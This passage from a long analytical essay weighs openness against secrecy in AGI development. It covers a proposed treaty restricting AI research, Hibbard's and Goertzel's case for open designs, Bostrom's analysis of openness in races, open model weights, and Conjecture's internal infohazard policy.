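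Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that limits on computing can't work for long without them. The treaty would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations and would monitor runs above 10²². It would leave alone any cluster of up to 16 H100s, a common AI chip, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Such a cluster would need two years to reach the prohibited level but only about a week to reach the monitored one. Meanwhile, better algorithms have been cutting the computing needed for a given level of capability to about a third each year. At that rate the requirement falls by a factor of 100 in a little over four years:

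3ᵗ = 100, so t = ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years

An unmonitored cluster could then train, in about a week, a model that only a prohibited run could produce today. A single discovery could bring that date forward. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. The calculation is a good argument that a treaty on chips would become less effective if research continued. It doesn't show that a publication ban would stop the research, since a laboratory can improve its algorithms without telling anyone.

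The draft therefore covers much more than publication. A domestic agency in each country would keep in touch with researchers in nearby fields, penalise violations and contain accidental restricted discoveries. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics, governments could track where those researchers work, and high-risk organisations might have to accept resident auditors. Scher and colleagues suggest that domestic enforcement could start with publication and funding, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. Under MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the treaty's technical body would also keep details of its tests of new AI models secret unless its director-general considers their release necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction.

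The closest legal precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about making nuclear weapons is "born secret", even if a private citizen comes up with it. Courts have never settled whether this violates the constitutional right to free speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from printing what it said was the secret of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. An American law against publishing machine-learning techniques would probably face the same free-speech challenge. Scher and colleagues also point to a voluntary precedent, the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists agreed on guidelines that ruled out some especially dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA.

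They raise the main objections to the treaty themselves, including that it could enable authoritarian rule by centralising AI infrastructure and having governments keep track of scientists. They answer that the current path is worse, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence, and that narrow powers and international oversight would reduce the risk of abuse. But nobody can control a superintelligence unless it is aligned, and they think developers are not on track to align one. Their comparison therefore relies on an outcome they consider unlikely, whereas the surveillance would begin as soon as the treaty took effect.

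Another objection concerns scope. Scher and colleagues hope the restrictions will do negligible harm outside AI, but admit that the restrictions may have to be fairly broad within it. They also leave room to restrict other approaches that seem likely to lead to superintelligence, such as brain-inspired AI and connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons. A list of forbidden topics would also be an attention hazard, since it would show careless builders which lines of research experts consider most powerful. The agency could keep its categories vague, but then honest researchers would not know what they were allowed to publish.

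Lack of political will is the most immediate obstacle. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the United States nor China is worried enough to sign. MIRI responds that political will for a policy often appears suddenly, after a crisis or a change in public opinion. It suggests that the two countries could begin with smaller steps, such as telling each other about major training runs.

Even with willing governments, verification would be difficult. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) acknowledged that benign AI is hard to distinguish from dangerous AI. He and his colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, perhaps a few hundred of them critical to frontier progress, so intelligence agencies could plausibly track most of them. They are less confident about tracking a handful of people pursuing an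 alternative to machine learning on ordinary computers. Yudkowsky envisioned a similar project in 2000, when he gave up on open source and decided that a small private team might be able to build a seed AI by itself.

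## The case for open AGI development: secrecy concentrates risk

In 2008, eight years after the Singularity Institute gave up its open-source plan, Bill Hibbard argued for open-source development in *Open Source AI*. He worried more about who would own the finished machine than about who might copy its design. He expected machines much more intelligent than people to do every job more efficiently, which would enrich their owners and leave most other people unable to support themselves. He also thought AI could let a small group take dictatorial control over everyone else.

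Hibbard started from the familiar problem that officials, managers and specialists who act as agents for other people can use their positions to serve themselves. The usual protection is to let people see what their agents decide. Superhuman AI would affect everyone, so Hibbard regarded its designers and funders as agents of all humanity, whether they liked it or not. He wanted law and public opinion to recognise this, and he thought preventing corruption would require open-source designs.

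Changing the law requires political debate, and Hibbard expected the debate about AI to be strenuous. He hoped that open designs would set a cooperative tone by reassuring people that they, and experts they trusted, had a part in the decisions. He was puzzled by the Singularity Institute's politics because Yudkowsky had expressed contempt for public opinion and politics, yet held that an AI must obey strict design constraints to avoid disaster. Hibbard asked who would enforce those constraints if governments didn't. He wondered whether the Institute meant to build an AI that would take control of the world before governments could react, and why it worked so hard at publicity if it had little regard for public opinion.

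He acknowledged that the Singularity Institute might be changing. Goertzel had become its director of research in 2007, and it was sponsoring OpenCog. In a 2010 essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Goertzel recalled that the Singularity Institute and his own company had provided OpenCog's first funding, and that the relationship faded after the Singularity Institute changed leaders. By 2012, according to Goertzel and Pitt, the Singularity Institute preferred closed development.

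Hibbard admitted that open source might help malicious and incompetent people build harmful AIs. He answered that benign and competent people should build better ones first, and that their AIs should then stop the harmful ones. He expected democratic governments to win this race because they control more technological resources than any other institution, and because years or decades might pass between the first human-level AI and an explosive increase in intelligence. Scott Alexander's Dr. Amoral wins his race by skipping the safety work. Hibbard was counting on governments' greater resources to outweigh that head start, and on there being enough time to use them.

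Hibbard distinguished secret AI from nuclear and biological weapons, which look like a counterexample because humanity has arguably benefited from keeping their details secret. He argued that these weapons are useful only for killing, and that rulers have a reason not to use them because doing so would destroy productive capacity and cost the rulers their legitimacy. Rulers with a secret AI, however, could become richer and more powerful by using it every day, and could use it to stop anyone else from building one. This is a good reason to fear a secret AI in selfish hands, but it doesn't cover accidents caused by careless builders who have no wish to destroy anything.

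Hibbard also drew on his experience with Vis5D, which he released in 1989 and describes as the first open-source system for three-dimensional visualisation. None of the problems he had feared occurred, and the people who gathered around it were more generous than the users of a proprietary system in his university department. He called this evidence anecdotal, and it also concerns software whose careless use could hardly have caused a catastrophe.

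### Why a closed group may not be safer

Goertzel and Pitt admitted that their preference for openness was intuitive. Their first reason was distrust of self-appointed elites who claim to know what is best for everyone, even if the members are saints. They had more faith in what large numbers of people can work out together. Part of this argument is about legitimacy, which no experiment could settle, because a group might make excellent decisions and still have no right to make them for everyone else. But the claim that a large community would build a safer system than a small team is empirical.

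They supported that claim with Linus's law, a saying from software development: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." In their view, it is very hard for a closed project to get as much criticism as public code does. Researchers can test this by comparing how quickly people find flaws in open and closed projects, although results from ordinary software may not apply to AGI.

A design can also contain a conceptual mistake that its programmers faithfully reproduce. Outside theorists can discuss in general terms what would make an AGI friendly, but they need to see a specific design to find its flaws. Hibbard had made a similar point about Yudkowsky's hope of proving that an AI would stay friendly. Hibbard doubted that such a proof was possible and thought that, without one, the next best thing was for as many intelligent people as possible to examine the design. Like the Institute's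 online critics, he worried that a proof might contain errors, and he added that a large community could check whether the actual system met the proof's assumptions. A closed group could invite a few outsiders to do this, but the group would be choosing who criticized its work.

Goertzel and Pitt also doubted that a closed group could keep an AGI out of the wrong hands. Someone might subvert its leadership, outsiders might seize the work by force, or a member might defect for money, power or a grudge. They wrote that history is full of such cases but didn't name any. Even if theft is common, that wouldn't show that publication is safer, since a theft may give the design to only one more group, while publication gives it to everyone who can use it. A stronger form of the argument is that critics still lack the design after someone steals it.

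Goertzel and Pitt's remaining argument was that terrorist groups, though numerous, make little use of the plentiful public knowledge about dangerous technologies. They thought the reason was sociological: people who join such groups tend not to be the ones who can turn published research into working systems. They admitted that nobody could estimate the size of this effect from first principles, or even say how safe the world currently was. Their observation can be tested against the record of attacks, but it covers only some of the people who worry the Singularity Institute. It does not cover a start-up in a hurry, for example, which has the engineering skills that terrorists lack.

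Goertzel and Pitt did not consider openness a panacea either, because a malevolent group could copy an open project's code and develop it separately.

### Building early, while systems are weak

The last proposal in Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt's 2012 paper "Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness" is to develop AGI sooner. They acknowledge that this sounds like an odd way to keep progress measured, but they argue that computers, programming languages and algorithms keep improving, so the same ideas would take longer to turn into a working AGI in 2012 than in 2022. If researchers start early, they have time between steps to study the system and revise their theories of AGI ethics. If they wait, people who care less about ethics can combine the same ideas with much better hardware and rush ahead.

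Goertzel and Pitt's proposal supports openness, although they did not say that researchers should study these early systems in public. If a system is slow and not very capable, strangers can download it without much danger, and critics can experiment on it while mistakes do little harm. Goertzel had come closer to calling for public study in his 2010 essay, which described responsible development as proceeding "carefully and openly". He wanted researchers to build artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot maids, and to develop a theory of AGI ethics from experiments on them. Humanity would then decide collectively whether to continue, pause or build an AI guardian to prevent dangerous technology.

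In the same essay he wrote that he worried much more about nasty people using early AGIs for massive destruction than about a sudden takeoff. This worry is awkward for an advocate of open source, because publishing the code of early AGIs makes it easier for nasty people to get them. He said only that people must think hard about the risk and protect against it as necessary.

Somebody can also keep a copy of a published system that is harmless on current hardware and run it ten years later on machines that, by Goertzel and Pitt's own reasoning, will allow much faster progress. Their proposal also depends on when people act on it. In 2012 Goertzel and Pitt could write that practical work was in no danger of outpacing ethical theory. That is hard to maintain in 2026, now that companies have trained far more capable systems with far more computing power.

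### Secrecy and cherished errors

The engineer Arthur Kantrowitz, whom Bostrom quotes on the status insiders gain from secrets, gave a more general account of how secrecy damages an organisation. "The Weapon of Openness" (Kantrowitz, 1989) argues that a democracy in a long peacetime rivalry would have the advantage even though anything it tells its own public also reaches its adversaries. The title phrase came from the physicist Niels Bohr, who had failed to persuade Roosevelt and Churchill that living with nuclear weapons required more openness.

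Kantrowitz distinguished between ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, and "cherished" errors, which powerful people want to keep for reasons of prestige, politics or money. In open science, researchers argue about cherished errors in journals and at meetings. In a secret project, the argument almost inevitably becomes political, and the stronger side wins even if everyone uses scientific language. Insiders have little incentive to change this, because many of them get their power mainly from access to secrets.

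Suppose the chief scientist of an AGI company has persuaded investors to fund one architecture, and a junior researcher thinks an AI built on it will pursue goals that nobody intended. If the design is secret, the only people who can judge her argument may owe their jobs to the chief scientist, whereas a public design would let her look for support at other institutions.

Kantrowitz thought that this kind of corruption spreads slowly from person to person, so a new organisation whose staff come from open institutions can keep secrets for a while without losing its good habits. He used this to explain why secret research worked in the Second World War, and he was convinced that the results would have been quite different if the United States had entered the war with an old, well-developed system of secrecy.

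Kantrowitz also drew evidence from the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government. A former director had objected to open research on cryptography because a handful of mathematicians, with no access to the agency's secrets, might show other countries that their codes were insecure. Kantrowitz inferred that the NSA expected a small open programme to find techniques that other countries' best secret efforts would miss. He asked why, if so, America's secret efforts wouldn't miss such techniques too.

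A sympathetic review, *Thoughts on the weapon of openness*, criticises Kantrowitz for giving few concrete examples and even fewer sources. It also points out that private companies usually develop their products in secret and don't seem to decay as he would predict. A commenter on the review added that the NSA probably discovered differential cryptanalysis, an important method of attacking codes, years before open researchers did. The commenter also saw no obvious decline between the 1950s and the 1980s in organisations that do secret technical work. Both sides agreed that secrecy has drawbacks, and that the main uncertainty was whether these get worse over time. This empirical question is important for AGI. If the drawbacks stay roughly constant, a careful laboratory might accept them for decades, but if they get worse, even a laboratory that starts out well will eventually make bad decisions.

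Kantrowitz did not want to publish everything. His example was the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned American missile defence that an enemy might defeat with decoy warheads. He would have kept decoy designs secret while funding open research on the basic science of telling decoys from warheads, so that the public could judge whether the defence would work. At the end of the essay, he listed AI among the technologies whose military uses might rival nuclear weapons, and wrote that living with them would take much more openness.

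### The petition for transparent AI

Hibbard and Goertzel took their case to the public in 2016. *Transparent AI* (Hibbard, Baladis and colleagues) asked people to sign a petition for developing and deploying advanced AI openly. iCog Labs, an Ethiopian firm that works with Goertzel, put the petition online. The article behind it, *Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Goertzel, Hibbard and colleagues), called for transparency about both what people use AI for and how it works.

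The main argument for transparency about how AI is used concerned manipulation. Internet companies already used AI to model their customers and persuade them to buy products or support candidates. An AI that spoke as well as a person could hide such persuasion in ordinary conversation, where people couldn't resist it because they wouldn't notice it. Publicity about military uses could also create pressure for treaties like those banning chemical and biological weapons. Groups that think they are losing a race to develop AI might take risks with public safety, and the public can object only if it knows about those risks.

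Goertzel and colleagues expected the world's computer scientists to find vulnerabilities in openly published AI designs and propose fixes, as they do for Linux. They also argued that openness is fairer. Companies bring proprietary technology to poorer countries when they see a profit in it, whereas local enthusiasts can adapt open technology immediately, without pirating it.

In *Getting the word out about the petition*, Hibbard (2016) asked supporters to publicise the petition. The AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna replied that it combined demands better kept apart. She thought transparency about the uses and workings of AI was very important, but she considered it dangerous to open-source advanced AI, especially buggy code that laypeople could do harm with, or code with no safeguards against bad actors. She quoted an OpenAI researcher who had said the company shared its work by default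 but was "not obligated to share everything".

Hibbard answered in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* with the example of Volkswagen, which trade secrecy had allowed to say that its emissions software did one thing when it did another. Outsiders couldn't know what the software was for without seeing how it worked, and he asked how anybody would know that Alexander's Dr. Good was really good. Government inspectors could examine the code in confidence, but Hibbard thought AI was so complicated that companies would easily capture their regulators, and that only an informed public could prevent this. The Volkswagen example supports independent inspection, and publication only if no inspector can stay independent.

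Hibbard expected the first human-level AI to need computing resources that only a few institutions have, and to gain knowledge by interacting with the world, so he thought governments could detect Dr. Amoral's secret project. He later added in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency* that algorithms give bad actors little advantage, because their systems mainly need data about the world, and governments could detect the data collection.

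Goertzel and Pitt, Hibbard's allies on openness, had written almost the opposite in 2012. They opposed a ban on AGI research partly because they thought monitoring it would be next to impossible. Other countries can observe the large physical effects of nuclear tests, but a country could break an AGI ban with much less chance of detection. A failed ban might also push the work towards states that care less about ethics. If Goertzel and Pitt are right about monitoring, Hibbard loses his main safeguard against people who misuse an open design, but if he is right, a treaty against AGI would be easier to enforce than they believed. Investigators could test whether monitoring works by trying to find large training projects from their use of electricity, chips and data.

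### Approved researchers, and whether AGI is a trick

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes an international AGI project whose scientists might have to live in physical isolation and communicate with the rest of the world through a single vetted channel. Many countries could have a say in the project's aims, but in principle it might employ only one scientist. In a review of the book, Goertzel (2015) called this outlook "Friendly AI vanguardism", the belief that the world can trust only a small, exceptionally rational group to build a safe AGI. He acknowledged that Bostrom never quite recommends such a group.

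Goertzel objected to the assumption that a few brilliant people could solve the problem by thinking hard, without the usual process of building things and learning from the results. He also quoted Hruy Tsegaye, an Ethiopian writer who later helped launch the petition. Tsegaye expected whoever had guns and money to control the chosen few, who would then use AGI against the majority. Bostrom's arrangement is meant to avoid this by giving many countries a say in the project's aims. But those countries would depend on the isolated scientists to tell them whether the machine actually had those aims, which is the problem Hibbard identified in 2008.

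The petition drew comments from readers alarmed by the idea of public AGI code. In *Transparent AGI*, Goertzel (2016) conceded that any particular AGI *might* be safer with a chosen group than with everyone, depending on how benevolent the group was, how many capable but irresponsible people were around, how much computing power the system needed, and whether everybody else would start a fight over being excluded. But he thought an open community would build a different and better AGI, because it would include a greater variety of skilled people and no commercial goal would narrow their thinking. He thought his critics were wrong to assume that the AGI would be the same whoever had it.

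He suggested analysing the choice with a decision tree but didn't draw one. A much cruder calculation gives an idea of how much better the open system would have to be. Suppose a closed group would run one AGI with a 20% chance of disaster, while ten groups would run the open version, each with an independent chance q of disaster, and a single disaster is irreparable. Openness is then safer only if

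1 − (1 − q)¹⁰ < 0.2, so q < 1 − 0.8^(1/10) ≈ 0.022

If failures are independent, each open system would have to be about nine times safer than the closed one. The figures are invented, and assuming independence weakens Goertzel's case, since groups that run the same code share many of the same flaws and fixes. If all ten systems would fail in exactly the same circumstances, openness is safer whenever q is below 20%. Goertzel also guessed that several AGIs would keep one another in balance, in which case the world might be able to recover from one failure. So the answer depends heavily on whether the world can recover from a single careless builder's failure.

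Goertzel and Hibbard both thought the dispute depended partly on what an AGI will be like. Goertzel accepted that there is a reasonable argument for secrecy if AGI rests on a small, simple design that gives anyone who "knows the trick" a dramatic advantage, and if we trust the people who hold the secret. He expected a more complicated system, in which many components do different jobs and years of gradual improvement make them work together. Outsiders can contribute a great deal to a system like that. He also thought a large company couldn't keep it secret for long because employees come and go.

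Goertzel's point about leaks is less convincing than his point about contributions, because a complicated system is harder to take to a new employer than a single trick. An engineer who changes jobs can take the main ideas with her but not the whole system, so her new employer may still be years behind. Today's language models fall somewhere between a single trick and a complicated system. The transformer is a technique that fits in one paper, but companies have surrounded it with years of engineering. Goertzel argued that the apparently decisive case against openness, that bad people will take an open AGI and kill everyone, ignores too much. He did not claim to have a decisive case for openness.

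### Open designs and open weights

Goertzel has more recently proposed spreading hardware as well as code. *The Path to Robust deAGI*, the Lifeboat Foundation's repost of an abstract for his talk at a Linux conference, describes a decentralised system that would combine his Hyperon AGI project with a blockchain and community-owned clusters of chips. The system is meant to prevent any single corporation or state from capturing AGI. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Shapira describes Goertzel's position in their debate as a case for "decentralized acceleration". Shared hardware would help people who have a design but can't afford to run it. It could also weaken Hibbard's safeguard, because a project that doesn't need its own giant data centre is harder to notice.

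Goertzel now also makes a commercial case for openness in *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*. He says governments and regulated industries increasingly want AGI infrastructure that they can verify instead of taking on trust, and he thinks closed laboratories with huge, opaque models are badly placed to supply it. We can test this by watching what such customers buy. *Sentient Foundation launches $42M program to back open-source AGI builders* (Turner, 2026) reports on a non-profit that will give grants to and invest in people building AGI in the open, on the grounds that a handful of corporations should not control the future of intelligence.

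Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, warns in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) of a "permissioned frontier", where the best scientists can work on the most advanced AI only by joining one of a few secretive laboratories. He argues that if AI threatens the whole species, more of these scientists should be studying the danger. His slogan is "Safety is not secrecy. Safety is error correction." Kantrowitz had made much the same argument about weapons research.

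Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta is the most prominent American developer of open models, said in August 2026 that the biggest risk from AI was one entity having too much control, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Meta was then releasing the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer, and promised to release the weights of a version of its larger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks.

The older arguments for open designs don't all apply to open weights. Hibbard, Goertzel and Pitt were mostly defending source code that people can read, and nobody can find a conceptual mistake by reading billions of learned numbers. Researchers can run the model, try to modify it and look for behaviour its developer missed, but they may not be able to tell where that behaviour came from unless the developer also publishes its training methods and data. Another advantage of a published design is that critics can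 examine it before anyone has built the system.

Hibbard's reasons for not fearing careless builders also apply much better to published designs than to published weights. He reasoned that these builders would need enormous computing resources and large amounts of data about the world. But someone who downloads weights gets a model that has already learned from the data, and running a model takes far less computing power than training one.

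Releasing a model's weights spreads power more than publishing its design does. A small university can't afford to train a frontier system from a published design, but it may be able to use a finished model. It still depends on the company that trained the model to release the next one. Companies have a commercial reason to stop releasing open models, because rivals can copy and adapt them (Fortune, 2025).

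Zuckerberg has also kept the option to stop open releases for safety reasons. In 2024, according to Fortune, he said it might not be safe to open-source a model after a significant change in AI capabilities. Axios reported that when Meta returned to open releases in 2026, he said its independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release met them.

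## The middle position: publish some things and withhold others

An AGI project could publish its goals and safety methods while withholding its training code, though the Singularity Institute and its critics mostly argued about whether a project should be open or closed as a whole. Bostrom considered the kinds of openness separately in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016; published in *Global Policy* in 2017). He thought some kinds were good on almost any view, while others were good only for now, or only if we care mainly about people who are already alive.

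### What openness does to a race

Bostrom expected openness to speed up AI only modestly. Releasing existing code lets more people use it, but so much was already public in 2016 that the gain would be small. In the longer run, firms that have to give away their ideas earn less from them and may spend less on research, but researchers at different firms also waste less effort rediscovering the same things. Bostrom couldn't say which effect would be larger if a law or custom pushed everyone towards openness. He thought progress would probably speed up if a single laboratory chose to open up its basic research. That would leave less time to prepare for advanced AI, and safety research might fall behind, since safety researchers already share most of their work and would gain less from extra openness.

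He worried more about competition. If every developer has the same algorithms or code, only computing power and data separate the leader from the rest, so more groups will be close behind. If a team needs six months to build and test its controls after the AI works, it can take that time with a year's lead, but in a close race it risks losing to somebody less careful, as Scott Alexander's Dr. Good does. Safety measures that reduce performance raise the same problem. A leader can accept a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one only if no other group is about to overtake it.

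Openness also changes who can win. In a footnote, Bostrom gives a model that he calls too simple to be realistic. Building an AI takes k key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of r per year. A group of n people who work together for y years then finds all the ideas with probability

P = (1 − e^(−rny))ᵏ

With the illustrative values r = 0.02 and y = 5, a team of ten is about 290 times as likely to succeed as one person working alone if three ideas are missing. If somebody publishes two of the three, the team is only about seven times as likely. So openness helps small groups if the last obstacle is an idea, but if it is computing power, openness helps whoever can buy the most of it, probably governments and large companies.

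Goertzel had guessed that several AGIs would keep one another in balance. Bostrom found this "quite problematic" as an argument for openness. Developers who share code may build AIs with the same flaw, and AIs that balance one another might still not protect people. He observed that competition among many modern humans did little to protect the other hominid species.

His verdicts differ for each part of a project:

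| What a project opens | Speed of progress | Closeness of competition | Leader's room to pause | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Modestly faster if developers choose openness, unclear if a rule forces it | Closer | Smaller | Good in the near term, dangerous in the final stages |
| Data | Much as for code, though many data sets suit only one application | Much as for code | Much as for code | Much as for code, with privacy as an extra concern |
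| Safety techniques | No separate estimate | No harm unless other secrets come out too | No harm unless other secrets come out too | Good |
| Capabilities and forecasts | No separate estimate | Possibly more intense | Possibly smaller | Mixed |
| Goals, plans and governance | No separate estimate | Less hostile | Larger, if rivals expect to share the benefits | Generally good |

Openness about safety techniques seemed "unambiguously good" to Bostrom, provided it doesn't spill over too much into other forms of openness. Secrecy prevents outsiders from improving either a system's safety or its performance, but he argued that outside criticism is more valuable for safety, because developers get less objective feedback on safety and can more easily fool themselves about it. He allowed that outsiders might dilute the focus of an exceptionally altruistic group, but added that most groups will think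 they are exceptionally altruistic.

Whether laboratories should disclose their capabilities is harder to judge. If a laboratory reveals how powerful its systems are, governments can see when to step in and society can prepare. But in a model that Bostrom built with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, the race to build AI becomes more dangerous when developers know more about each other's capabilities, even if they learn nothing about how to build an AI.

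### Whose lives count

Whether to publish science and code also depends on whose interests we count. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, and Bostrom thought that a superintelligence might greatly reduce that rate. Anyone who gives special weight to people alive now therefore has a strong reason to want superintelligence soon.

The extinction risk worth accepting for openness depends heavily on whether future generations count. As a rough calculation, suppose openness would bring a superintelligence forward by one year and save everyone who would otherwise have died in that year. If only present people count, openness would save almost 1% of them, which would justify accepting almost one extra percentage point of extinction risk. If future generations count equally, the acceptable risk is far smaller, because extinction would also prevent every later life, while a year's delay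 would do very little harm to the distant future. Bostrom gives no such figures, and he thinks openness would have only a modest effect on when superintelligence arrives.

Earlier AI might also benefit future generations by preventing other catastrophes. In 2000, for example, Yudkowsky hoped that a seed AI would prevent a nanotechnology catastrophe. Bostrom was therefore uncertain whether faster AI development would be good for future generations. He was less uncertain about close competition, which he thought was probably bad for them because it takes away the leader's chance to pause. People alive today have more reason to favor close competition, since it makes a monopoly on the benefits less likely. To one person, a small share of an enormous future may be worth nearly as much as a large share, and far more than nothing. So two people who agree on all the facts about a piece of code could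 still disagree about publishing it if one gives more weight to present people and the other to future generations.

If dangerous AI is far off, a laboratory might reduce the conflict by publishing now and stopping later, since anything it publishes today will have spread before dangerous AI arrives anyway. Ilya Sutskever recommended a similar approach to OpenAI. But a laboratory that can stop publishing whenever it likes can't credibly promise to share advanced AI, and the hope of sharing was a large part of the case for openness. Bostrom also noted that it may be easier to open a closed project than to close an open one, which is a reason to start closed.

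### Dividing up the technical material

Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, accepted Bostrom's distinction between strategic information, such as goals and timelines, and technical information. Bostrom had mostly treated science and source code together, but she thought papers and data were both more essential to research and less dangerous than code. It is hard to rebuild a program from a paper, and even someone who does may struggle to reproduce the results without the right settings. This argument gets weaker as AI systems get better at writing code from a description. Withholding code also prevents critics who can't rebuild the program from testing it.

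Krakovna thought it dangerous to release all of an AGI's code, but she also opposed withholding all of it. She suggested publishing the objective function, the code that specifies what the system is supposed to achieve, and withholding the optimisation code that finds ways to achieve it. The public could then check whose values the system was meant to serve without learning how to build one.

Krakovna's division would work well for a system whose goal is written explicitly in readable code. But companies train language models partly to predict the next word and partly to produce answers that people, or other trained networks, rate highly. The public would learn rather little about what the finished model will do from the code for this training. The division is still useful if we apply it to other things, such as the written principles that a company trains its model to follow.

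She also recognised that outsiders can't easily verify what a company has shared, so nobody could strictly enforce either openness or secrecy. She thought the leading companies should agree on guidelines anyway, because there was little downside.

### One written rule, step by step

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* turned this sort of guidance into a procedure. Conjecture is a London start-up founded to work on AI alignment, and Conjecture put the policy on its website in July 2022. The policy covered only information that could speed up the development of AGI. It listed five examples that staff should presume to be hazardous:

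- code that trains networks faster
- a new technique for doing so
- a specific new theory that leads to such techniques
- the fact that Conjecture has used a known technique for this purpose
- the fact that Conjecture is interested in using one

The last two are what Bostrom calls attention hazards.

Suppose a Conjecture researcher studying how a network stores facts notices a change that would make training faster. She takes it to her project lead or to the "infohazard coordinator", a role held by the chief executive, Connor Leahy. For a new project, Leahy and the project lead discuss what it covers, what people have already written down, who knows about it and who ought to know. They then choose one of three levels: *secret* (only named individuals may know), *private* (only named groups may know) or *public* (anyone may know).

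Under this test, any new technical or conceptual project that could "conceivably" lead to progress in capabilities should start as a secret. If the researcher asks for secrecy, Leahy has to grant it unless he can show that the matter is too complicated to accept immediately. The team then moves its notes into a restricted folder and lists everyone who knows the secret.

If she later wants a colleague's help, she asks the project lead and gives every member a chance to object. Leahy settles any objection, and he can veto a new member even if everyone else accepts them. Conjecture explained this caution by calculating that if each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that they all do is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%.

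Publishing takes two more steps. First, every member of the project and Leahy must agree to reclassify the secret as private. Then every member must agree again to make it public, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must approve. Conjecture was still recruiting these outsiders, and its provisional list included Yudkowsky and the alignment researchers Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth. Any one member of the project can block publication, and the policy provides no appeal. A researcher who wants to publish can propose it again, or ask for a different rule at the company's quarterly review of the policy.

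One reader of the policy warned that decisions by consensus would be slow, and that outsiders might take months over something the team expected to take days. The same reader thought Leahy would have trouble planning, because no one else would know all the secrets and be able to discuss them with him. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023), by two anonymous writers, criticized the policy for concentrating power in the chief executive, since staff might not know about projects that increased the risk from AI. The writers also found Conjecture's new research plan hard to assess because it was withholding the details. They suggested showing the plan to a small group of trusted researchers if there was a concrete hazard, and otherwise publishing more of it.

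Conjecture reported in *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022) that no other organisation had publicly committed to a similar policy, and that it knew of only one that had privately adopted one. Meanwhile, other developers kept releasing more capable systems. The policy may still have kept some of Conjecture's ideas from spreading, though outsiders can't check. The company also decided to publish its ordinary research faster and with less polish, so a strict rule for hazardous work doesn't have to stop a laboratory from publishing its other research.

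Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, recommended in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) that conferences and journals hold two separate reviews. Ordinary reviewers would ask whether the authors had thought seriously about the consequences of their work, and would expect more thought about a breakthrough than about a small improvement. A second group with wider expertise would review papers flagged as a significant risk. It would first look for a way to publish the work in some form, by redacting parts of it, limiting the code to vetted people or releasing it in stages, as OpenAI had done with its language model GPT-2.

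Partnership on AI warned reviewers not to judge a paper only by the risks its authors admit, because authors would soon learn to hide them. It also questioned whether an advisory body could enforce its decisions. An American biosecurity board once recommended redacting some research but changed its mind after seeing a revised manuscript, so the case did not show whether the scientists would have complied.

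The two rules differ most when nobody knows whether a result is dangerous. Conjecture would keep it secret, whereas a conference that followed the partnership's advice would probably publish it. This matters because most results in basic AI research are uncertain in this way. The partnership observed that a new gradient-descent technique is so far from any application that its possible consequences are "combinatorially many".

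### When safety research improves capabilities

Publishing safety research while withholding capability research requires somebody to tell them apart. Conjecture expected its alignment research to produce insights into making AI more capable, and this happened across two groups in a documented case.

In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic published *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, a paper in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its output. An induction head is a part of a transformer that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever followed it. If "Harry Potter" appears early in a text, the head makes "Potter" more likely the next time "Harry" appears. Olsson and colleagues argued that these heads might account for much of a model's ability to learn from its prompt. They hoped that understanding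 models in this way would help make them safe.

Later that year, Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues introduced an architecture called H3 in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*. They wanted an alternative to attention, the part of a transformer that compares every word with every other, because the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. State space models, which process a text in sequence, need less computation on long texts but were worse at language. To find out why, Fu and colleagues tested them on two small artificial tasks, one of which they called "Induction Head", citing the Anthropic work. The models had trouble recalling earlier words and comparing words across a text, so Fu and colleagues designed H3 to do both. H3 matched attention on the artificial tasks and came close to a transformer at predicting ordinary web text.

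So H3 did draw on published interpretability research, which helped its designers diagnose what the older models lacked. It is harder to say how much difference this made, because the other task, associative recall, was years older and might have revealed the same weakness. H3 didn't replace the transformer, though Dao and Albert Gu built on it in 2023 in Mamba, a better-known architecture. It would be a stretch to say that withholding the induction-heads paper would have prevented any of this.

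This case is a reason not to review papers by subject alone. The Anthropic paper helped H3 most by describing something transformers do well, even though it contained no recipe for a better model. Nate Soares had worried about MIRI's abstract results for the same reason in 2018. Conjecture's test would probably have kept the paper secret, because publishing it could conceivably advance capabilities. But then interpretability researchers elsewhere would have lost a result that many of them went on to use.

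In *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan thought the question had no general answer, because whether to publish depends on how much a result helps alignment compared with how easily it improves capabilities. They recommended that researchers publish work widely if it has low potential to improve capabilities, and first show work with high potential to a few trusted people.

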